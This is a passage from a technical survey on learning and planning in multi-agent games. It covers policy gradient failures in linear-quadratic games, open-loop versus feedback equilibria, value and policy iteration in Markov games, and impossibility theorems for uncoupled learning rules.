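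The proof adapts the previous section's argument about strict saddles. That argument assumed that the Jacobian is bounded everywhere, which fails here because the cost is infinite for policies that do not stabilise the system. The proof therefore uses a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where the policies are stabilising and the gradients are smooth. The same argument applies there, and the standard stable manifold theorem gives the surface of zero volume.

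An equilibrium that repels must be of this mixed kind, because the eigenvalues of the Jacobian cannot all be negative. They sum to the total curvature of each controller's cost in that controller's own parameters, which is positive at a best response.

The matrices P_i and Σ depend on all the policies at once, which makes a formula for the Jacobian unwieldy. The researchers instead drew random games, solved for an equilibrium and computed the eigenvalues numerically. In some families of games, up to a quarter of the draws had an equilibrium that repels. They then ran policy gradient on two of them, each with two state variables and two controllers. The first has

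A = [[0.588, 0.028], [0.570, 0.056]], B₁ = (1, 1), B₂ = (0, 1)

Controller 1 acts equally on both state variables, but its objective weights the second 100 times more heavily than the first. Controller 2's objective weights the first variable about seven times more heavily than the second, but it can act directly only on the second. It can influence the first only through the small entry 0.028 in A or through controller 1's reaction. Both controllers have a small penalty on control effort, R₁ = R₂ = 0.01.

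The controllers started within a distance of 0.25 of the equilibrium and took steps of size 0.05. The Jacobian's eigenvalues at the equilibrium are

| Game | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| First | 10.88, 2.02, −0.21, −0.06 |
| Second | 9.76, 0.54, −0.01 + 0.08i, −0.01 − 0.08i |

In the first game, each update shrinks a small displacement from the equilibrium by 54% in one direction and 10% in another, but grows it by about 1% and 0.3% in the remaining two. The starting policies that lead to the equilibrium form a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. In the second game, the displacement grows by roughly 0.05% per update, and the controllers spiral outwards.

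In both games the policies ended in a limit cycle, and different starting points led to the same one. The time average of the policies was not the equilibrium, so averaging does not help as it does in matching pennies. Smaller steps would not help, because the equilibrium is repelling at every step size. The researchers expect controllers that estimate their gradients from data without bias to behave the same way, since on average they follow the same continuous-time motion.

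The theorem establishes only that the controllers avoid the equilibrium. The evidence for the cycles comes from simulation.

### Opposed costs

Zero-sum LQ games behave better. One controller minimises, and the other maximises, the total of

zᵀQz + uᵀR_u u − vᵀR_v v

where u is the minimiser's control and v is the maximiser's. The maximiser benefits from deviations in the state, so its cost violates the assumption in the 2019 model that every Q_i is positive definite.

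The Jacobian also differs in a zero-sum game because its off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs. In the one-variable game above, both off-diagonal entries were 8.89, which produced the negative eigenvalue. Reversing the sign of one entry changes the eigenvalues to 8 ± 8.89i, whose real parts are positive. As Mazumdar and colleagues note, no equilibrium of a zero-sum LQ game can be a saddle of the kind in their theorem, so policy gradient converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps.

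Convergence from farther away has so far required the controllers to take turns. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) uses a nested method. For each policy L of the maximiser, the minimiser runs policy gradient until it finds its best response K(L), and then the maximiser takes one step. The minimiser thus solves a regulator problem that stays fixed while it learns. The maximiser climbs a single function of L, the cost at (K(L), L), which provides a measure of progress that simultaneous learners lack.

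They prove that the average squared size of the maximiser's step direction falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and that convergence becomes geometric near the equilibrium. They assume that the penalty on the maximiser's effort is large enough to keep the value of the game finite, and that Q − LᵀR_v L is positive definite at the equilibrium. After each step, the method moves L back into a set where this second condition holds. In many of their simulations, the method converged without that correction.

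*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) removes both the correction and the assumption behind it, and lets either controller lead. Unlike a single controller, the maximiser may have reason to make the system unstable, since that can raise the cost without limit. The cost can also stay finite while the system is unstable, so a finite cost no longer proves that a pair of policies stabilises the system. The method therefore requires both controllers to keep to stabilising policies.

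### Finite horizons and noise

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium…*, also study general-sum LQ games with any number of controllers, but their setting differs from that of the 2019 result, which they seem to contradict. Their game ends after T steps, random noise disturbs the state at each step, and every controller learns a separate matrix for each step. They also assume that the equilibrium is unique. Mild conditions guarantee this over a finite horizon, but it is unclear whether the 2019 games have only one equilibrium.

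Their main theorem concerns natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the state's covariance and so cancels the factor Σ. They measure progress by how far each controller's cost would exceed its equilibrium cost if all the others played their equilibrium policies. They prove that the sum of these gaps shrinks by a constant factor at every update.

In the proof, gradient domination shrinks each controller's own gap in proportion to its size. But each controller computes its gradient against the others' current policies, which are not yet at equilibrium, and this adds an error that grows with the others' gaps. A condition on the noise ensures that the reduction exceeds the error. The error term contains the factor (N − 1)², so it is zero when there is only one controller. A similar theorem covers plain policy gradient under its own noise conditions.

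The condition is demanding. In Hambly and colleagues' two-controller example, the state would shrink by at least 85% per step without control, the entries of the B_i are at most 0.05 in size, and the game lasts two steps. The condition also holds in large populations where each controller's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and in both cases the controllers barely affect one another.

When the controllers know the system's matrices, their policies follow the same path under natural policy gradient at every noise level. Each update subtracts 2η(R_i K_i − B_iᵀP_i Ā), with the matrices for the relevant time step, and neither this expression nor the recursion for P_i contains the noise. Hambly and colleagues suggest that noise helps the controllers escape traps, but it cannot do so here. The noise condition only limits which games the proof covers.

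The finite horizon offers a better explanation. At the last step only the final cost remains, so the best policies for that step do not depend on any earlier ones. For the first of the 2019 games, the matrix that governs learning at the last step is

[[1.02, 1], [0.147, 0.157]]

Its eigenvalues, about 1.17 and 0.011, are both positive, so the last-step policies converge regardless of the policies at earlier steps. Once those are fixed, the policies one step earlier can converge too, as long as the matrix for that step has eigenvalues with positive real parts. With an infinite horizon, each controller uses the same matrix K_i at every step, so there is no last step whose policies can converge first.

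Hambly and colleagues reran that game with a horizon of ten time steps, and their results fit this account. They used natural policy gradient with a step size of 0.1 and started within 0.25 of the equilibrium. Within 1,000 updates, both controllers' costs were less than 0.5% above the equilibrium level, even with no noise. With a step size of 0.001 and starts up to 0.42 away, they report that a noiseless run of 10,000 updates diverged, but that it converged when they gave the second controller a larger step size or started closer. The failed run may have been too short, because 10,000 updates at that step size remove only about 20% of the error in the slow direction at the last time step.

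Noise can affect whether learning converges when controllers estimate their gradients. In another game, with 200 simulated runs per estimate, learning diverged when the noise variance was 0.001 or less. At a variance of 0.1, the error fell below 5% within 300 updates, although the game violated the theorem's noise condition. The noise may have helped by making the estimated covariance more reliable, since natural policy gradient divides by this estimate, which can be nearly singular when the state hardly varies.

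### Changing the costs or the goal

The infinite-horizon game can also be made to converge by changing what the controllers minimise. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, add a penalty for departing from a guide, which can be any set of policies that stabilises the system:

ρ E Σ_t z(t)ᵀ(K_i − G_i)ᵀR_i(K_i − G_i)z(t)

G_i is the guide for controller i, and ρ is the penalty weight. At the guide, the penalty adds a positive definite matrix to the game Jacobian. For large enough ρ, this matrix outweighs any negative eigenvalues, and policy gradient converges from nearby starting points.

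However, it converges to an equilibrium of the modified game. The new equilibrium is roughly a weighted average of the original one and the guide, with weights 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ/(1 + ρ), plus an error that depends on how much the change in policies alters future costs. In the one-variable game, a guide at k₁ = k₂ = 1 makes that equilibrium attracting once ρ exceeds 1/3. This guide introduces no bias, but choosing it requires already knowing the original equilibrium.

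Li and colleagues reproduced a limit cycle in an LQ game and then added a deliberately inaccurate guide. A weight of 0.001 on the guide stopped the cycling, and the policies settled close to the true equilibrium. Larger weights moved the policies further towards the guide. An engineer would therefore want the smallest weight that works, but the theorem does not give its value in advance.

If the controllers can learn the system's matrices, they can avoid policy gradient. For zero-sum games, *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos, 2026) estimates the matrices from data and repeatedly solves the Riccati equation for the estimated system. Over T steps, the total cost exceeds the equilibrium cost by an amount that grows only like √T. For general-sum games, *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic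 Dynamic Games* (Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which policy iteration converged much faster than several forms of policy gradient.

A shared potential function would also restore a way to measure progress. But requiring an exact potential can be restrictive when every controller uses the full state, as Etesami (2026) notes in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*.

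Controllers can also aim for low regret instead of equilibrium. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues, 2025) starts each controller with a policy that helps keep the system stable and lets it learn corrections based on past disturbances. The state depends linearly on these corrections, so convex costs remain convex in the quantities being learned. If each controller sees only the state and its own costs, its regret over T steps grows at most like N²√T, up to logarithmic factors. The regret per step therefore falls towards zero, even with arbitrary bounded disturbances and costs that change over time.

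The controllers' policies can cycle endlessly even if a controller does nearly as well as its best fixed policy in hindsight. Barakat and colleagues prove that the controllers track an equilibrium only when they all have the same costs, and how closely they track it then depends on how quickly the costs and disturbances change.

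## Planning and dynamic programming with several decision-makers

Policy gradient can fail in an LQ game because the controllers never reach an equilibrium, even though one exists. A controller that knows the system and everyone's cost functions can compute a solution in advance with the exact methods of optimal control and dynamic programming, rather than searching in small steps. These methods can also fail when there are several decision-makers. Two methods that agree for a single controller give different answers, some iterations never converge, and a game may have so many solutions that separate planners choose incompatible ones.

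### Plans and policies

A solution to a control problem can be written as an open-loop plan, which is a list of controls fixed at the start, or as a feedback policy, which is a rule for choosing each control from the current state. If a single controller faces no random disturbances, an optimal plan and an optimal policy steer the system along the same path, so engineers can compute whichever is easier.

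Take a system with two steps, starting at x(0) = 1:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + v(t)

One player chooses u(0) and u(1), the other v(0) and v(1), and each pays x(2)² plus the squares of its own two controls.

In the open-loop game, each player chooses both of its controls, taking the other player's controls as fixed. A small increase in u(t) changes the first player's cost at rate 2x(2) + 2u(t), so at an equilibrium every control equals −x(2). There are four controls, so x(2) = 1 − 4x(2), which gives x(2) = 1/5.

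We solve the feedback game backwards. At the last step each player again chooses −x(2), so x(2) = x(1)/3, both controls are −x(1)/3, and each player's remaining cost is 2x(1)²/9. At the first step each player therefore minimises its own squared control plus 2x(1)²/9. This gives u(0) = v(0) = −2x(1)/9, and so x(1) = 9/13.

| | First control | Second control | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
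| One controller, either method | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two players, open-loop | −1/5 | −1/5 | 3/25 = 0.120 |
| Two players, feedback | −2/13 | −3/13 | 22/169 ≈ 0.130 |

The feedback players apply less control at the first step and more at the second than the open-loop players, and both end up with a higher total cost. Each knows the other will respond to x(1) with the control −x(1)/3. If one player pushes x(1) down by 0.03, the other will push 0.01 less at the next step, which offsets a third of the reduction. An open-loop player takes the other's second control as given and so expects no such offset. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference by including the other player's future policy as a constraint in each player's optimisation problem in the feedback game. It also derives equations for intermediate games,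 where each player observes only some of the others.

A single controller also reacts to x(1) at the second step, but the two methods still agree. Its second control already minimises its own cost, so a small change in that control has no first-order effect on the cost. In a game, the other player's second control minimises a different cost, so a small change in it does have a first-order effect on the first player's cost. Open-loop and feedback equilibria, provided both exist, follow the same path if the players share one cost or if their costs are exactly opposed. In both cases, each later control is at a stationary point of everyone's cost, so reactions have no first-order effect.

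*Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (Rowold, Langmann and colleagues, 2024) computes open-loop and feedback Nash equilibria for racing cars and finds that the two can produce fundamentally different driving. Many racing planners optimise each car's trajectory in turn against the other's latest trajectory. If the trajectories stop changing, they form an open-loop equilibrium.

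Replanning at every step adds feedback to an open-loop plan, but it does not necessarily produce a feedback equilibrium or even change the path. In the example, the open-loop players reach x(1) = 3/5, and if they plan again from there, both choose −1/5 as before. However, a player who knows that the other will replan can lower its cost from 0.120 to 0.116 by acting less strongly at the first step, choosing about −0.145 instead of −0.2. The replanning players are therefore not at an equilibrium of the game they are actually playing.

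Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, distinguishes weak from strong time consistency. A solution is weakly time consistent if the rest of it still solves the rest of the game when everyone has followed it so far. It is strongly time consistent if this holds whatever the players did earlier. The open-loop plan in the example is only weakly time consistent. If a mistake left x(1) at 0.9, the plan would still prescribe −0.2 for each player, whereas the equilibrium from that state is −0.3 each. The feedback policy −x(1)/3 gives the equilibrium control with or without the mistake.

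The gap between open-loop and closed-loop equilibria can be small when players barely affect one another. Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games*, study N players who each control a separate system and interact only through their costs. In their reference game, each player's equilibrium policy depends only on its own state, so no player reacts to another and the two equilibria coincide. Under their weak-interaction assumptions and for large enough N, if the actual cost matrices differ from the reference ones by at most ε, the mean squared gap is at most a constant times N³ε². The gap therefore vanishes as N grows if ε shrinks faster than N^(−3/2).

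### Value iteration

Dynamic programming computes feedback policies, and its convergence guarantee carries over to two-player zero-sum Markov games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley replaced the maximum in value iteration with the value of a matrix game. For each state, the planner builds a matrix with one entry for each pair of actions, equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The state's new value is what the maximiser can guarantee in that game. If two estimates of the state values differ by at most d, their matrices differ by at most γd in any entry, and the value of a zero-sum matrix game never changes by more than the largest change in an entry. The update therefore shrinks differences by the factor γ, as it does for one agent. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) shows that value iteration still contracts when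 one central player interacts separately with each of the others, but that other network shapes make stationary equilibria intractable to compute.

In a general-sum game, the matrix at a state may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so dynamic programming has no single value to pass back to earlier steps (*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, 2021). *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2000) proves by induction that, over a finite horizon, any fixed rule for selecting an equilibrium of a matrix game gives a Nash equilibrium of the whole game when applied backwards from the last step. After the first move the players follow an equilibrium of the shorter game, so the first matrix contains the payoffs they will get, and neither gains by deviating from the equilibrium selected there. Different rules lead to different equilibria, and the policies depend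 on how many steps remain.

Backward induction starts from the last step, so it does not apply to a game without one. Kearns and colleagues report a discounted game in which, for any fixed rule for selecting equilibria, value iteration keeps returning to policies that are not even approximately in equilibrium. They also prove that value iteration converges if each player instead maximises the payoff it can guarantee against any opponent, but the resulting policies need not be an equilibrium.

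### Q-values and cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, explain the failure with a game that has two states and no chance events. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 moves in state 2. The mover either keeps the game in its own state or sends it to the other. With γ = 3/4, the rewards are

| Move | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
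|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send. Player 2 then prefers to send too, because that gives player 1 another chance to send, which would earn player 2 another 3. But if player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep, and then player 2 prefers to keep too. So no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, even though the players always know the state and never move at the same time. In the only stationary equilibrium (one whose policies depend only on the state), player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

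Value iteration normally derives a policy from Q-values, which are the expected returns from taking each action in a given state and then following the policy. For a single agent, Q-values are enough, since the action with the largest Q-value is optimal. At the equilibrium of this game, player 2's Q-values in state 2 are 4 for keeping and 4 for sending, so any mixture of the two is a best response. Equilibrium requires the mixture that makes player 1 indifferent in state 1, but player 2's Q-values do not determine that mixture.

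Player 1's Q-values do not determine player 2's probability of sending either. In the slides *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) add an amount x to player 1's reward when player 1 sends and also when player 2 keeps. Sending now gives player 1 an extra x immediately, so state 2 must be worth 4x/3 less to player 1 to maintain the indifference between sending and keeping. In player 1's Q-value for player 2 keeping, the extra reward x cancels the discounted loss of ¾ · 4x/3 = x. Both players' Q-values are therefore unchanged, but player 2 must now send with probability 5/12 + x/3, which is 5/12 when x = 0 and 3/4 when x = 1. An algorithm that derives its policy from the Q-values alone cannot be right in both games. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that storing the states' values alongside the Q-values might avoid the problem, but they knew of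 no algorithm that did so.

When value iteration starts from zero in the original game, the mover in each state picks the action with its higher Q-value, and the choices repeat every five sweeps:

| Sweep | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Send | Keep |
| 3 | Send | Send |
| 4 | Keep | Send |
| 5 | Keep | Keep |

The update does not contract because a tiny difference in one player's values can flip that player's choice and cause a large jump in the other player's values. In one sweep of the cycle that the values settle into, keeping is worth 5.19 to player 1 and sending is worth 5.13, so player 1 keeps. State 1 is then worth 2.62 to player 2, whereas it would have been worth 6.37 if player 1 had sent.

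Zinkevich and colleagues propose treating the cycle as a solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of stationary policies, and no player can gain by deviating at any stage. A stationary equilibrium is the special case in which the sequence has one policy. Value iteration works backwards in time, so the players must follow the computed policies in reverse order. In this game the five policies form a cyclic equilibrium, which is better than the stationary equilibrium for whoever is moving. Depending on the stage, state 1 is worth between 5.2 and 6.8 to player 1, and state 2 is worth between 4.3 and 4.7 to player 2, compared with 4 for each in the stationary equilibrium.

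Zinkevich and colleagues prove that value iteration finds a cyclic equilibrium after finitely many sweeps in every game of this type, if ties between equilibria are broken in favour of the one with the largest total payoff. In other games, the values stay within bounds, so they must eventually come close to repeating. If the values after k more sweeps are within ε of the earlier ones, no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating from the resulting cycle. They leave open how many sweeps it takes for the values to come this close and how long the cycle will be. The players also need a common clock, because the right action depends on the stage of the cycle as well as the state.

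A finite discounted game always has a stationary equilibrium, so in such games the cycle is a substitute for a stationary equilibrium that value iteration failed to find. Under other objectives, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. Thuijsman, Vrieze and Flesch (1997) describe a three-player game with long-run average rewards whose only equilibria are cyclic.

### Policy iteration

With one agent, policy iteration is usually faster than value iteration. It calculates the exact value of the current policy, switches to the best action in each state given those values, and repeats. No switch lowers the value of any state, and there are finitely many policies, so it must stop at an optimal one.

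The direct extension to zero-sum games, which Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed in 1969, solves the matrix game at each state to get a policy for both players, then calculates the value of that pair as if both policies were permanent. This method is often called naive policy iteration, and it can cycle even in a game with one state. Let γ = 3/4 and let the maximiser's rewards be

| | Minimiser: stop | Minimiser: continue |
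|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: A | 0, and the game ends | 1, and play continues |
| Maximiser: B | −1, and play continues | −1, and play continues |

The value of the game is 0, with the maximiser playing A and the minimiser stopping. Suppose the initial guess is 4. Then B seems to be worth −1 + ¾ · 4 = 2, while A is worth 0 because the minimiser would stop, so the maximiser chooses B. But playing B forever is worth −4. With −4 as the new guess, the minimiser would respond to A by continuing, since 1 + ¾ · (−4) = −2 is less than the 0 from stopping. The maximiser still plays A, because B now seems to be worth −4. Playing A against a minimiser who always continues is worth 4, the initial guess, so the cycle repeats. Any initial guess above 4/3 or below −4/3 leads to this cycle. Value iteration started at 4 reaches the correct value, going to 2, then 0.5, then 0.

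The single-agent proof fails because each round improves both players' choices, and one player's improvement is the other's loss, so the value of their pair of policies can rise or fall. Hoffman and Karp's older method avoids this by holding only one player's policy fixed and calculating the other's best response to it. In the example it reaches 0 in two rounds, but every round requires solving a full Markov decision process.

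Filar and Tolwinski tried a repair that needs less computation in 1991. Naive policy iteration is a form of Newton's method for reducing the squared Bellman residual, a measure of how much one more sweep of value iteration would change the values. Their algorithm shortens each step until the residual falls by enough, which should rule out cycles. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) disproves their convergence theorem with a three-state game in which the maximiser has only one action. The squared residual has kinks where the best action changes. At such a kink, no step length reduces the residual enough, so the algorithm searches for one forever without reaching an optimal policy.

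Two recent repairs to policy iteration add some value iteration. Winnicki and Srikant (2023) propose one of them in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Their method uses lookahead, which amounts to running several sweeps of value iteration before choosing the policies, and they prove that it converges exponentially fast. In the example, two sweeps lower the guess from 4 to 0.5, and from there the players choose A and stop.

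Badger and colleagues accept the naive step only if it reduces the residual by at least the factor γ, if necessary after a few extra sweeps. Otherwise they discard it and run one ordinary sweep. Their method is therefore no slower than value iteration in the worst case, and it is typically much faster. In tests on Markov games with 200 to 1,000 states, its median solving time was 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration. Naive policy iteration was just as fast on those games, but it got stuck in a cycle on a related set of inventory problems. All these repairs rely on the contraction in zero-sum games, so they do not carry over to general-sum games.

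### Incompatible halves of different solutions

Computing an exact equilibrium of a general-sum game may not be enough for a planner that controls only one player, because the other players may follow a different equilibrium. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games. As Kearns and colleagues note, all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and a policy from one equilibrium can be paired with the opponent's policy from another. General-sum games lack these properties and can have very many equilibria.

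Even LQ games with a single state variable do. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, give a method for finding all the equilibria in linear feedback policies when N players steer one number. There can be up to 2^N − 1 of them, and some of their seven-player games had all 127. Equilibria were most numerous when the players had similar costs. If all players have the same cost σz² + u_i² per step, the full number exists whenever the uncontrolled state grows by a factor of at least

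(N − 1)√σ + √(σ + 1/γ)

per step. This result assumes a pattern in the solutions of one equation that Cavalagli and colleagues observed numerically but did not prove.

Two players are enough to see the danger. Let

z(t+1) = 2z(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t)

with σ = 5/16, no discounting and policies u_i = −k_i z. From z = 1, the equilibria are

| k₁ | k₂ | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
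| 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Each player does best in the equilibrium where the other applies most of the control. If two planners each select their own favourite, both use a gain of 0.25, and the state grows by 50% per step instead of halving. Both players' costs are then infinite, although each planner has solved the game correctly. If only one planner selects the symmetric equilibrium instead, the gains are 0.71 and 0.25, and the state still grows by about 4% per step.

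The planners can avoid the mismatch by agreeing beforehand on a rule for choosing an equilibrium. When all players have the same cost, the symmetric equilibrium that stabilises the system is a natural choice, because Cavalagli and colleagues prove that exactly one exists and give a formula for it. There is no such obvious choice when the players have different costs.

A common rule for choosing an equilibrium may not be enough if the planners work from samples. For games with too many states to list, Kearns and colleagues estimate each matrix from simulated moves. Small sampling errors can change which equilibrium the rule selects, so two players who run the same program with different random numbers may end up with policies from different equilibria. The algorithm's guarantee requires both players to use the output of a single run.

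## Proofs that no learning rule or fast algorithm works for every game

The failures described so far are specific to particular methods, and several can be fixed. For example, extragradient steps converge in the game xy, where gradient play spirals outwards, and a few sweeps of value iteration stop naive policy iteration from cycling. But several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, no method works in every game. Some restrict what a player knows, some restrict the form of the learning rule, and others restrict only the computing time or the number of gradients an algorithm may look up.

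### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Gradient play is an uncoupled rule, meaning that each player uses its own payoff function and the others' observed strategies, but not their payoff functions. In 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that for some families of games, no smooth uncoupled rule always converges to equilibrium. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) presents that proof for one family, then extends it to quantum games.

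Three players stand in a circle, and each wants to choose a different action from the next player's. Player i earns aᵢ for playing its first action when the next player plays its second, 1 for the reverse, and nothing if the two actions match. When every aᵢ equals 1, this is J. S. Jordan's three-player game, mentioned earlier. The family contains all such games with every aᵢ close to 1.

Three players with two actions each cannot all differ from their neighbours, so they have to randomise. If xᵢ is player i's probability of playing its first action, player i is willing to randomise only if

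aᵢ(1 − xᵢ₊₁) = xᵢ₊₁

so the only equilibrium has xᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ/(1 + aᵢ). A player's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on the payoffs of the player before it and not on its own. If a₃ rises from 1 to 1.2, player 1 has to move from 0.5 to about 0.545, although player 1's own payoffs are the same as before.

Suppose that each xᵢ changes at a rate Fᵢ, which depends smoothly on all three strategies and on player i's own payoffs, and that every Fᵢ is zero at the equilibrium of each game in the family. If we start from aᵢ = 1 for every player and vary only a₃, the equilibrium value of x₁ moves through an interval around ½, while x₂ and x₃ stay at ½. Player 1's payoffs are the same in all these games, so F₁ is the same function of the strategies in all of them and must be zero at each of these equilibria. So when x₂ = x₃ = ½, F₁ is zero for every x₁ near ½, and its derivative with respect to x₁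 is also zero there.

The same argument applies to the other two players. The matrix of derivatives of F therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. For an equilibrium to attract nearby players at an exponential rate, all these eigenvalues need negative real parts, which is impossible if they sum to zero. (The game Jacobian has the opposite sign convention because it describes costs.)

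Plain gradient play produced the same zeros in Shapley's game. Hart and Mas-Colell's argument shows that no smooth uncoupled rule can remove them. The argument works at every game in the family, since we can vary one aᵢ at a time from any starting values, so the failure is not confined to one unusual set of payoffs.

The theorem assumes that the rule is deterministic, does not change over time, and uses no memory beyond the current strategies. It also requires exponential convergence near the equilibrium. Rules that use randomness and memory can avoid its conclusion. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that uncoupled players who recall the last two periods can reach an equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice, if the game has one, and that random experimentation with finite memory can bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game. Other rules achieve similar results even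 when players cannot see each other's actions. These methods search for an equilibrium by trial and error rather than by following a gradient.

### Rules that anticipate

A higher-order rule also keeps extra variables that summarise past payoffs. The simplest example is anticipation, in which each player replaces its current payoffs p with p + γṗ, a forecast of its payoffs a time γ ahead. Here ṗ is the rate of change of p. Each player estimates it from a running average of past payoffs, so the rule remains uncoupled.

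In Jordan's game, plain gradient play near the equilibrium has eigenvalues −1 and ½ ± 0.87i, so the players spiral outwards. If players have perfect forecasts and look γ units of time ahead, each eigenvalue λ becomes λ/(1 − γλ). Its real part is negative when γ exceeds the real part of 1/λ, which is ½ for the complex pair, so players who look more than half a unit of time ahead converge. The Hart–Mas-Colell proof does not cover these players because their matrix of derivatives has extra rows and columns for the stored variables, which can have negative entries on the diagonal.

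Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that this also holds beyond Jordan's game. In games made up of pairwise interactions, for every isolated equilibrium in which each player mixes all of its actions, some higher-order version of gradient play converges to it from nearby. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. In their simulation of Jordan's game, one anticipating player was enough to bring all three players to equilibrium while the other two used plain gradient play.

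However, the rule has to suit the game. Multiplying player 1's payoffs in Jordan's game by a positive number m changes nobody's best responses, so the equilibrium stays where it was, but it multiplies the eigenvalues of plain gradient play by the cube root of m. The players then have to look ahead by more than ½m^(−1/3) units of time, so a forecast of one unit works when m = 1 and fails when m is below ⅛. Toonsi and Shamma prove that for every linear higher-order version of gradient play that converges in the original game, there is an m that makes the equilibrium unstable. Their existence theorem also doesn't give the players a way to find a suitable rule.

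*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) later extended both results. It proves that suitable rules exist for isolated, fully mixed equilibria in general finite games, provided a certain matrix is invertible. It also constructs pairs of games for which no single smooth higher-order rule of this kind works in both. Both games have four players and use the same payoff matrices. In one, each player's payoff depends on the next player in a circle; in the other, players 1 and 4 play each other, as do players 2 and 3.

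The two games have the same equilibrium, and the proof compares their matrices of derivatives at that point. As in the Hart–Mas-Colell argument, no player reacts directly to its own displacement. The two matrices are then identical except that the columns for player 2's and player 4's strategies are swapped. A strategy over four actions has three free probabilities, so three pairs of columns are swapped, which reverses the sign of the determinant. But if all the eigenvalues of two real matrices of the same size have negative real parts, their determinants have the same sign. A rule can therefore be exponentially stable in at most one of the two games.

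A learner with extra memory can also lose its single-agent guarantee. In one coordination game, two players earn 1 each if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. The game has two equilibria in fixed choices and a third in which both players toss a coin. The 2023 paper proves that any higher-order gradient rule that converges to the coin-tossing equilibrium must be internally unstable. If such a learner faces constant payoffs, its stored variables need not settle, and it may never find the best action. Missing the coin-tossing equilibrium matters little in this game, because ordinary gradient play can reach the two better equilibria.

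### A loop of equilibria

The theorems above concern players who lack information. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove a limit that holds even if the learning rule uses everyone's payoffs. They allow any continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on the current strategies, in continuous or discrete time. Their counterexample is a game from a 1986 paper by Kohlberg and Mertens:

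| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row: C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. Starting at (A, A), the row player can shift probability from A to C without either player wanting to deviate. From (C, A) the column player can shift to B, and the loop continues through (C, B), (B, B), (B, C) and (A, C) back to (A, A).

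Suppose a rule converged to exactly this loop. All pairs of strategies would then flow into a thin tube around it. The tube has a hole through the middle, but the space of strategies is solid, and a continuous flow cannot create a hole in a solid. Some starting points must therefore stay away from the loop forever. Milionis and colleagues make this precise with the Conley index, a topological quantity that would have to be the same for the loop and the whole space.

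The theorem requires every equilibrium, and no other point, to be recurrent. A point is recurrent if play can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. A rule that always moves straight towards (A, A) reaches an equilibrium from every start, even in this game. It still fails the requirement, because it carries players away from the other equilibria on the loop, so those equilibria are not recurrent.

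The game is also degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain coincidences that give a player more best responses than usual. For example, when the row player chooses B, all three columns give the column player a payoff of 0. Almost every small random change to the payoffs removes these coincidences and leaves a finite, odd number of isolated equilibria. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that passes their test. The rule picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it, at a speed that falls to zero at every equilibrium.

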